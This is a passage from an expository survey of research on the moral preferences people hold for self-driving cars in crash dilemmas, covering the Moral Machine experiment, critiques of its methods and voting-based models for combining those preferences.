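The same person can also give one answer as a citizen and another as a customer. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs, and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points when people judged how moral it was, and 50 when they judged it for other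 people's cars, but only 33 when they judged it for a car they would buy.

Economists call this a social dilemma, because everyone would prefer other people's cars to make the sacrifice. Governments often solve such problems by regulation, but most participants disapproved of regulating these cars. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if no rule required it to minimise casualties and 21 if one did. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule could lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. That conclusion depends on what people said in 2015 about a product they had never used, and the researchers warned that opinions might change.

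People can approve of a policy for self-driving cars without wanting to buy a car that follows it. This doesn't mean they are confused about their values, since someone can think a policy fair and still hope to be exempt from it. But a designer who copies "what people want" will build a different car depending on whether people were asked what is moral or what they would buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues also found that only 23% of people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. This fits badly with the other studies. In Frank and colleagues' first study, 63.5% to 78.5% of participants let the passenger die in a one-for-one choice, possibly because the drawings showed the pedestrian on a marked crossing. The contrast between the van and the cliff shows that such details can reverse a majority.

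### Seconds, screens and steering wheels

Some differences between studies might come from the equipment. In their 2019 comparison of methods, Sütfeld and colleagues gave half of their 85 participants a virtual reality headset and about four seconds per choice, and the other half an ordinary screen and no time limit. Everyone saw both a realistic road scene and a plain text version. The choices were much the same across these conditions. The clearest exception came in a second experiment, where 93 people spared elderly pedestrians more often when they could see them than when they read the word "elderly". The word may have made participants think only of the person's age, or they may have mistaken the elderly figures for younger adults.

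Whether people are tested in virtual reality or by survey matters far more in the dilemma about pushing someone in front of a trolley than in traffic dilemmas. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists an experiment in which 70% of people sacrificed the one person in virtual reality, but only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the method matters less in traffic dilemmas because people can more easily fall back on existing habits and values, and because these dilemmas seldom set a moral rule so sharply against the outcome.

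The results on time pressure are harder to reconcile. In the second experiment, a limit of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for sparing the young over the old, but people were no more inclined to stay in lane. Either they made more mistakes or they didn't have time to finish comparing the victims. A limit of about four seconds had no clear effect.

The 406-person survey collected answers with and without a 15-second time limit. From its counts, 64.4% of answers favoured swerving under the limit, compared with 60.8% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

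Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested 31 students in a driving simulator at the University of North Florida. The car travelled at about 35 mph (56 km/h) with no working brakes. A bus and a truck approached in the other lane, one behind the other. When they were two seconds away, the rear vehicle pulled into the student's lane. The researchers counted a choice as utilitarian if the student avoided hitting the bus, which would presumably hold more people. They varied how long the two vehicles were in view before reaching the student.

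The share of utilitarian choices was 44% when students had 4 seconds, 74% with 5 and 61% with 7. Wang and colleagues conclude that more time leads to more utilitarian choices, but the drop at 7 seconds does not support this. The results also differed greatly between the two arrangements of vehicles. When the truck pulled out from behind the bus, students could avoid the bus by steering right, and 80% of choices were utilitarian. When the bus pulled out from behind the truck, the researchers counted steering left as the utilitarian choice, and the figure was 40%. Students steered right about twice as often as left in both arrangements, so many of the "utilitarian" choices may have been a reflex from driving on the right. Everyone also went through the scenarios in the same order, so practice could have affected the results.

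| Study | Shorter time | Longer time | What changed with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 5 seconds | 30 or 60 seconds | People spared pedestrians more often |
| Sütfeld and colleagues | 1.2–1.6 seconds | About 4 seconds | Preferences by age became weaker |
| *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* | 15 seconds | No limit | People favoured swerving slightly more often |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 seconds in view | 5 or 7 seconds in view | Drivers avoided the bus less often |

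These experiments limited the time for different parts of the task. A limit can change an answer only if it is shorter than the time people would otherwise take. In Sütfeld and colleagues' first experiment, between 72% and 82% of the answers given without a time limit came within about four seconds, so the limit hardly restricted anyone. In the 406-person survey, the 15-second limit cut into reading time, since people in a trial run had needed 15.5 seconds on average. The Florida students always had two seconds to react once the rear vehicle moved. Any extra seconds came before that, when they could look at the traffic but did not yet know that they would have to choose.

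The studies also asked different questions. Sütfeld and colleagues asked which of two figures on the road to spare, with nobody in the car at risk. In the two studies that set passengers against pedestrians, participants with little time to decide favoured the pedestrians, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists a 60-person driving experiment in which time pressure made self-sacrifice more common. Goodall had worried that a frightened driver would save himself at a neighbour's expense. These results suggest the opposite, although none of the participants was in real danger.

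### The same act by a person and by a car

All of this assumes that people want a car to do what they would want a driver to do. Kallioinen and colleagues tested this by showing some participants a human driver and others a self-driving car in the same situation. In the virtual reality study, the type of driver made no significant difference to which action people preferred. A second study, in which 368 people watched simple animations, found small differences.

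In one of these animations, the car could stay on course and hit the pedestrians ahead or swerve and hit a single pedestrian at the side. In every group but one, support for swerving jumped once there were two people ahead instead of one. Among people who imagined standing in the car's path and judged a human driver, it jumped only when there were three. Swerving would have spared them, so self-interest cannot explain their reluctance.

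When swerving would endanger the car's occupant, people judging a self-driving car became more willing to accept it once there were two pedestrians ahead, whichever perspective they imagined. For a human driver, the answer depended on perspective. Observers clearly preferred the driver to risk his own life only when there were four pedestrians ahead, while people who imagined being a pedestrian tended to prefer it even when there was one. The greater agreement about the self-driving car is mildly good news for anyone looking for a shared target. But the evidence is modest, because it rests on interactions between three factors, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.029.

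*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2023) seems at first to contradict these findings. In its first experiment, 360 people read about crashes that had already happened and rated how justifiable the action was from 1 to 6. The average was 3.64 when a human driver had acted and 3.18 when a self-driving car had done the same thing. A second experiment with 755 people found a similar gap, 3.39 against 2.86. A third group in that experiment read about a car whose driving system was named Alina, and their average was 3.11.

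The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. In the first experiment, people rated a human driver who died to save five pedestrians at 4.79, and one who killed the five to save himself at 2.31. They rated a car that made the same choices at 4.30 and 1.99. Both of the car's ratings are lower, but the gap between the better and worse actions is almost the same, at 2.31 points for the car and 2.48 for the driver. Kallioinen and colleagues asked people only which action was better, so their study could not detect a penalty that applied to both actions.

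People could therefore judge a car more harshly than a driver even when it makes exactly the choice they would want a driver to make. Mayer and colleagues suggest this may be because people find it easier to imagine a driver's inner conflict, excuse a split-second decision but not one programmed in advance, or expect a machine to avoid the crash.

### Character, rules and outcomes in ordinary traffic

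Fatal dilemmas are rare, and they leave out much of what people notice about a driver. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied ordinary traffic instead, using the agent-deed-consequence model. In this model, people judge an event by the character of whoever acted (the agent), whether the act followed the rules (the deed) and how things turned out (the consequence). Each part corresponds to a tradition in moral philosophy: virtue ethics emphasises character, deontology duties and rules, and consequentialism outcomes.

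The researchers wrote short stories in which the driver's character, the driver's action and the outcome could each be good or bad, giving eight versions of each story. In one story, a parent rushing a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. In another, a man is taking a cat to the vet, and when his character is bad, he is violent towards a stray dog. Participants rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10.

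For the first study, the team wrote to nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. Of the 796 who took part, 457 remained after the researchers removed incomplete, uniform or suspicious responses. Each person judged two stories. About half read them, and the others watched them as computer-generated video clips.

The table shows how many points a good version of each part added to the rating. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

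| Part of the story | All ethicists | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | 2.39 (1.21) | 1.06 (0.50) | 3.72 (1.88) |
| Following the rule | 0.14 (0.07) | −1.37 (−0.69) | 1.66 (0.84) |
| Outcome | 1.05 (0.53) | 1.97 (0.99) | 0.13 (0.07) |

Character had the largest effect overall. Ethicists who watched the clips preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, while those who read the text preferred drivers who broke it. These opposite effects cancel out in the first column, so following the rule seems not to matter there. Cecchini and colleagues had not expected the opposite effects and offer no firm explanation, though the ethicists who read the text may have regarded the violations as trivial or justified. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample had found an effect for all three parts.

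The second study tested lay people. In a room with 360-degree projection, 146 students each judged 15 clips from five stories. They rated how acceptable the conduct was to them personally and for society, and gave higher ratings on the personal scale (5.69 against 5.18). On that scale, good character added 3.27 points (d = 1.16), following the rule added 0.88 (d = 0.31) and a good outcome added 0.73 (d = 0.26). The students therefore agreed with the ethicists about the importance of character. A closer comparison isn't possible, because the two groups saw different sets of stories in different settings.

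Cecchini and colleagues also used a questionnaire to sort the ethicists by moral theory, and found 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists. The effect of each of the three parts did not differ significantly between these groups. The researchers take this as a sign that experts reach similar judgements on ordinary traffic cases whatever their theory, and argue that it supports the idea that a car's decisions could feasibly be based on shared ethical judgements.

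The result is encouraging, but it does not show that individuals agree, because it compares the averages of three groups and people within each group may still disagree. If the researchers calculated Cohen's d in the usual way, the ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, so two ethicists could easily differ by three or four points about the same driver. The questionnaire also fitted its three intended categories poorly, which would make real differences between the theories harder to detect. Students classed as deontologists rated rule-breaking slightly above rule-following, which raises doubts about what the labels measure.

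The importance of character creates a further difficulty. Suppose, as a simplification, that the three parts add up:

$$\text{rating} = \text{base} + w_A A + w_D D + w_C C$$

Here A, D and C are 1 if that part of the story is good and 0 if it is bad, and each w is the number of points that part is worth. A car deciding what to do at a yellow light compares two actions by the same agent, so A has the same value for both and cancels out. The strongest finding in both studies, the effect of A, therefore doesn't help the car choose. Only the rule (D) and the outcome (C) remain. Among the ethicists, the effect of the rule reversed between text and video, and the effect of the outcome almost disappeared.

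For example, the car might have to choose between following a rule and having a minor collision, or breaking the rule and avoiding one. The difference in rating between the two is w<sub>D</sub> − w<sub>C</sub>. With the weights from the ethicists who read the stories, breaking the rule rates 3.34 points higher. With the weights from those who watched the clips, following it rates 1.53 higher. With the students' personal ratings, following it rates only 0.15 higher. A designer who wanted to use the experts' shared judgement would first have to decide whether the experts should read the stories or watch the clips.

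Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that their stories involved only human drivers, and that the extreme characters may have exaggerated the effect. They propose that a car could show something like good character by braking smoothly or giving way politely at junctions. This is plausible, since people describe driving as aggressive or considerate. But the drivers in the first study's stories revealed their character by how they treated a child or a dog, so the studies provide no evidence that smooth braking would have the same effect. Approval can also rise for reasons unrelated to driving. In Mayer and colleagues' experiment, the name Alina raised the car's average rating by a quarter of a point, although the car made the same choices.

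## The Moral Machine: forty million choices and how far countries disagree

Most of the studies described so far tested a few hundred people in one or two countries. A company that sells cars worldwide would also need to know whether people elsewhere want the same thing. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected through the online game whose data Agrawal and colleagues later modelled. On the main questions, players in almost every country leaned the same way, but much more strongly in some countries than in others.

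### How the website made a dilemma

The site opened in June 2016 and was eventually available in ten languages. Each dilemma showed two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one the car stayed on course and in the other it swerved, and skulls marked the people or animals who would die. The player answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings.

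The site had 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two on each of six characteristics (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one that was completely random.

To make a dilemma about age, the program chose how many characters to put on each side, from one to five. If it chose two, it might draw a girl paired with an elderly woman and a man paired with an elderly man. The younger member of each pair went on one side and the older on the other, so the car had to kill either the girl and the man or the two elderly people. For a dilemma about number, the program put the same characters on both sides and added up to four more to one side.

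The Moral Machine then randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or without any signals. These three features and the six characteristics are the study's nine attributes, which allow about 26 million different dilemmas. Because each attribute was randomised separately, younger characters were no more likely than older ones to be in the car's path or to be crossing on red.

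### Who played

About 2.3 million people played, and all of them had chosen to visit the site. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, only 27% were women. Most players who answered the survey had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues divided their American respondents into 280 groups by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each group by its share of the population in US census data. The results barely changed, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers, so the surplus of young men probably did not distort the American results much. But reweighting assumes that, say, a 60-year-old woman who seeks out the Moral Machine thinks like other women of her age and background, which the researchers acknowledged is a strong assumption.

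The worldwide averages also depend on how much each country counts. Awad and colleagues counted every decision equally, which gives more weight to countries with more players. They could instead have weighted countries by population, which would give more weight to China and India, or equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as China. They described all three options as justifiable and open to criticism.

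### The average marginal component effect

One decision reveals little about a player's reasons. Someone who spares a girl crossing on green instead of an elderly woman crossing on red may care about age, the law or both. Awad and colleagues separated the effects of these attributes with a measure called the average marginal component effect. For age, it is the difference between how often players spare younger groups and how often they spare older ones, averaged over the other features of the dilemma.

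The following table uses invented numbers for 1,000 age dilemmas.

| Situation | Dilemmas | Younger group spared | Older group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing signals | 600 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Younger group crossing legally, older illegally | 200 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Older group crossing legally, younger illegally | 200 | 55% | 45% | 0.10 |

The first step is to subtract the older group's share from the younger group's within each situation, which gives the last column. The second is to average the differences, giving each situation the same weight: (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.50. Simply pooling all 1,000 dilemmas would give 0.54, because the site happened to show the first situation more often. In symbols,

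$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{c} w_c\,\bigl[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{younger}, c) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{older}, c)\bigr]$$

where c is a situation and w<sub>c</sub> is its weight, here one third.

The real effect for age was 0.49, meaning that the shares of younger and older groups spared differed by 49 percentage points. In every age dilemma, players spared either the younger group or the older one, so the two shares add up to 100%. Players therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

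Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer were stronger. The weakest preference was for staying on course. Players chose to stay on course 53% of the time and to swerve 47%, an effect of 0.06, so omission bias was as slight here as in the Osnabrück experiment.

### Direction and strength

Two countries can disagree about direction, with one sparing the young and the other the old, or only about strength, with both sparing the young but one more consistently. The next table shows how far the 130 countries with at least 100 players differed. The ranges are approximate because they come from the scales of Awad and colleagues' charts. The last column converts each effect into the share of dilemmas in which players made the preferred choice.

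| Preference | Range of effects across countries | Share of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
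| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

Countries differ only in how strongly they hold the first five preferences. A car that followed the majority on age alone would do the same thing in every country. Some countries come close to indifference, but only on the weakest preferences, and Awad and colleagues report that players in nearly all countries favoured women at least slightly.

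How strongly players hold a preference still matters when two preferences conflict. If the car must hit either one girl or two elderly women, players who care more about age will spare the girl, and players who care more about numbers will spare the women. Two countries that both favor sparing the young and sparing more people could therefore have opposite majorities in this case.

### Three clusters of countries

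To find countries with similar preferences, Awad and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, in which a program starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It produced three large clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
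- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, as well as France and some territories with French influence.

Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young than those elsewhere, and players in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. The preference for people of higher social status followed the same pattern. Southern players also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally each varied little between the three clusters.

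*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which uses the data to test language models, lists scores for four countries. The scale runs from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | United States (Western) | Mexico (Southern) | China (Eastern) | Japan (Eastern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
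| Younger characters | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more people of any country ranked, not that they were indifferent to how many died. Even that weakest preference was an effect of about 0.4. If the effects for age ran from 0.4 to 0.6, American players spared the younger group in about 76% of age dilemmas and Chinese players in about 71%, a gap of five percentage points that appears as 0.53 on the scale.

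The clustering exaggerates small differences in a similar way. Awad and colleagues first rescaled the nine effects so that each had the same spread across countries. The preference for staying on course, which differs by about five points across countries, therefore influenced the clusters as much as the preference for sparing humans, which differs by about 20.

Chance also accounts for some of the differences. Players made an average of about 17 decisions each, so a country with 100 players would supply about 1,700 decisions, of which about 265 would be on age. The margin of error for its share would be about five points in either direction, so some smaller countries may look extreme by chance.

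The differences between countries follow known cultural patterns, so they aren't only noise. Players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more people (a correlation of 0.5) and for saving the young (0.43). The preference for sparing people who crossed legally was 3.4 percentage points larger where the rule of law was one standard deviation stronger. Players in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. This might reflect local attitudes, but Awad and colleagues suggested that players in unequal countries may have been unusually well off.

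### Disagreement within a country

People disagree more within each country than countries disagree with each other. About 20% of answers spared the older group in the country with the strongest preference for the young, and about 30% did in the country with the weakest. Both minorities are larger than the ten-point gap between the two countries.

Some of those answers may have come from players who usually favoured the young but gave priority to the crossing signals. A single dilemma avoids this complication because everyone sees the same signals. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, and players had to choose between him and an old man crossing legally. In that case, 35% of players spared the old man. When the choice was between a man and a boy with no difference in legality, and the car was heading for the man, only 11% spared the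 man. These figures combine all countries, but national averages are too close together to explain a split of 35 to 65, so most of that disagreement probably exists within countries too.

The players' backgrounds don't explain much of the disagreement either. Awad and colleagues tested the influence of age, gender, education, income, politics and religion on the answers of 492,921 people who had completed the survey. None had a sizeable effect, and none reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured women, for example, but women did so more strongly. A manufacturer therefore couldn't avoid the disagreement by offering different settings to older, richer or more religious customers.

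### Time to think and certain deaths

An article in The Conversation objected that questionnaire answers can't validly be compared with drivers' choices, because people can consider a questionnaire carefully, whereas a driver has only a split second before a crash. This is a sound objection to using the data to predict or imitate drivers. But Awad and colleagues wanted to know what the public expects of a car, and people can answer that better with time to think.

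Players had time to think, but nothing encouraged them to use it. They clicked through a game without hearing any arguments or having to give reasons. Many of their answers will therefore fall short of considered judgements, even though they were not snap choices made under pressure. Players also answered as onlookers, and the experiments by Frank and colleagues and by Kallioinen and colleagues suggest that some would have answered differently as passengers or pedestrians.

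The game also contained no uncertainty, which is a more serious limitation for design. It was always certain who was a child and who was an adult, and everyone the car hit died. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic, but needed them to keep the study manageable. A real car might have to choose between a 70% chance of injuring a figure that is probably a child and a 20% chance of killing someone who is certainly an adult. The game's data don't show how players would compare these risks. For Goodall's formula, the data provide no probabilities and cover only one level of severity, death.

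### When people can choose equal treatment

Players who thought a car should ignore age had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered general questions about how to program cars. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally.

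When people had to choose, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% would save women over men. But 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally when they had that option, and about 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. The exception was the number of lives, where saving more people remained the most common answer.

In a second study of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to still decide whom to save and whom to kill, but without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% chose this option, as did 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But when the feature was crossing the road illegally, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study of 993 people, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

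Bigman and Gray also asked what would happen if the game made players choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean people want racist cars.

In a reply, Awad and colleagues (2020) argued that the first study's wording had made equality look attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. With the second study's more neutral wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, so wording explains only part of the result.

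The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, most settings still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, the most common setting was the midpoint. The slider and dilemma results were contradictory only for social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider.

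These data are weaker evidence on age than they seem. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have kept many players near those choices. Players had also just chosen between groups in 13 dilemmas.

The game's main result could arise even if many players ignored age. Suppose 49% of players always spared the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, sparing each group half the time. The younger group would survive in 74.5% of dilemmas (49% + 25.5%) and the older group in 25.5%, a difference that corresponds to an effect of 0.49. As with the pooled Osnabrück choices, the average does not show how individuals differ.

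Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people favour the young if they have to choose, but would rather the car not choose by age. A designer who wants to follow the public has to decide which of these preferences to build in. Treating people equally is simple to implement, since the car can give every person the same value or not classify people by age. The car still needs a rule for whom to hit, such as staying in lane or sparing the larger group.

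### Whether a well-designed car would face such a choice

Many engineers consider the exercise irrelevant. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had driven millions of miles without ever having to choose between "the baby stroller or the grandmother" (Techdirt, *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up*, 2016). David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, went further, arguing that a self-driving car should never get into such a situation because its designers build it never to react too late (Caradisiac, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, 2026).

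Good design prevents many dilemmas but not all, as Goodall's example of the truck approaching from behind shows. The rarity of dilemmas is not a complete answer either. In Wiener Zeitung's *Fahrerloses Dilemma*, the psychologist Joshua Greene warns that even improbable events become probable with millions of cars on the road.

Nobody knows how rare these dilemmas are. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die in a crash cannot report having faced one, and that survivors may not have noticed that they faced one. Chatham's millions of miles are also few compared with the distance a large fleet would cover.

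The best answer to the engineers is that ordinary driving also divides risk between people, as Awad and colleagues note. For example, a car that moves left to give a cyclist more room increases the danger to its passengers and to oncoming traffic.

This answer justifies studying how cars distribute risk, but it gives less support to the Moral Machine's method, because players never weighed a slightly higher chance of a minor injury against a slightly lower chance of a death. The engineers are therefore largely right that forced-choice dilemmas are a poor model of everyday driving, though they would be wrong to conclude that a car makes no moral choices.

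### What a designer could take from the data

The most useful results are the preferences that point the same way nearly everywhere. Sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones would meet little opposition in any country studied, and both preferences held when people could set the sliders to equal treatment. A government can also use the data to see where its policy will be unpopular. Awad and colleagues expected a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child under rules that ignored age. They concluded that a government that chooses such rules should be ready to explain why, not that the rules should favour children.

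The effects cannot serve as values in the car's software because they depend on how the game set up its dilemmas. Awad and colleagues estimated that the effect for age would have been about half as large if the site had paired groups of similar ages as often as it paired younger with older. The figures for individual characters also depend on the setup, so they don't measure how much each life is worth. In the completely random dilemmas, players spared a cat on its own only 16 percentage points less often than an adult on their own, although the preference for humans over pets was the strongest in the study. The gap was probably this small because the other side could contain up to five characters, so players often sacrificed the single adult too.

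The philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using the data to test whether a car behaves ethically. He argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that such a test measures only how closely the car matches average opinion. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that players may be expressing personal desires and prejudices instead of values such as equality and justice. The sliders for social status support this concern, since players used them to reject a preference that their own choices had revealed.

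A designer who accepts that a car should follow public opinion still needs a way to reach one decision when people disagree. The average marginal component effect summarises disagreements but provides no rule for settling them. Several Moral Machine researchers later proposed a voting system trained on the players' choices to do this.

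## A voting system that combines many people's choices into one

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed that the car hold a vote among mathematical models of real people. They built such a system from Moral Machine data and meant it as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

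### From clicks to a decision

The system works in four steps. The first is to collect people's choices between pairs of options. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 players, or about 14 each. They described each option with 23 numbers: the number of each of the 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

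The second step is to learn a separate model of each voter. It is a random utility model, which assumes that a voter gives every option a score, and that the score varies somewhat from one occasion to the next:

$$U_x \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta^\top x,\ \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Here x is the option's list of 23 numbers and β is the voter's list of 23 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's average score, βᵀx. The actual score on a given occasion comes from a bell curve around that average with a variance of ½. The voter picks whichever option scores higher at the time, so the probability of choosing x over z is

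$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\bigl(\beta^\top (x - z)\bigr)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the average scores are equal, the voter picks x half the time. If x leads by 1, the voter picks it 84% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 98%. As in the Osnabrück models, software fits the weights to the recorded answers.

The third step is to average the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. This happens in advance, because running a million models would take too long in an emergency. In the fourth step, the car uses the average weights to score the options it faces and picks the one with the highest score.

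Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the last step gives the same result as a vote. The averaged model implies what share of voters would rank the options in each possible order. A voting rule can then pick a winner from those rankings. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Under a Borda count, each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it. Such rules often pick different winners, but here the option with the highest average score is a winner under all of them.

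The proof depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Braking swap-dominates swerving if every ranking that puts braking above swerving is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. In the random utility model, an option with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. The dominant option will therefore win or tie under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking.

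This theorem covers only the rankings implied by the averaged model, not the voters' own. The voting rules agree because step three has already averaged out the voters' disagreements.

### What the 98% accuracy measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging loses by comparing the system's choice in each of 3,000 dilemmas with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

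These figures show that one averaged model is a good substitute for a million separate ones. They don't show that the separate models describe real voters, since both sides of the comparison used those models. They also don't mean that 98% of people would agree with the car. The neural network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the players' decisions predicted only about 77% of them correctly.

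Noothigattu and colleagues could test the learning step only on simulated voters, because they knew those voters' true weights. With 10 weights to learn and 30 answers from each voter, the learned models picked the right winner from five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 weights, they did so 74.6% of the time. The Moral Machine models had 23 weights and about 14 answers per player, so many different sets of weights would usually fit a player's answers equally well. The researchers acknowledged that 14 answers may be too few, and suggested easing the problem by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

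Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used this approach to learn more from few answers. They modelled individuals and their group together:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here wᵢ is one person's list of weights, w<sup>g</sup> is the group's average, and Σ<sup>g</sup> describes how much members' weights differ and which weights tend to vary together. If someone has never faced a dilemma involving a pregnant woman, the model starts from the group's average weight for pregnant women. It then adjusts that weight if the person cares unusually strongly about babies, because people who value one tend to value the other. Kim and colleagues also replaced the 20 characters with shared features such as "old" or "female", which left fewer weights to learn.

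The researchers tested the model on players drawn from a pool of 10,000, using eight answers from each to predict the other five. Its accuracy improved steadily as the number of players rose from 4 to 128. A model that treated every player separately did not improve, because it did not use one player's answers to help predict another's. Among 1,727 American players, people also took longer to answer dilemmas where the group model was uncertain, putting the odds close to even.

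Until people with unusual views have given enough answers, the method estimates their views to be more typical than they are. Kim and colleagues did not try to combine the individual models into one decision, but cited the voting system as a way to do so.

### When the same person answers differently

Both methods also assume that a person has stable preferences to learn. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which 112 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They saw some of the pairs again in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answers about pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. On pairs that divided people, they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time, compared with a little under 50% for someone flipping a coin. Boerstler and colleagues cite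 similar results for trolley-type dilemmas, where 8–20% of participants switched sides.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The weights that best fitted a person's answers also changed between sessions. Models trained on the least consistent people were wrong up to 16 percentage points more often than those trained on the most consistent.

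Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. A designer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that the two can't be told apart from choices alone. The studies concerned kidneys, not cars, but the most unstable answers came from hard, contested cases, which are the ones where a car would need a vote.

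Averaging over a million people removes random changes of mind, but it can't recover what an undecided person thinks. Suppose one voter firmly believes that age should not count, and another is so torn about it that she spares the young half the time. The model gives both voters an age weight of about 0.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) trace this problem to forced choices. A person may have conflicting priorities, such as saving the most people and saving family. They may have no settled answer when asked to choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

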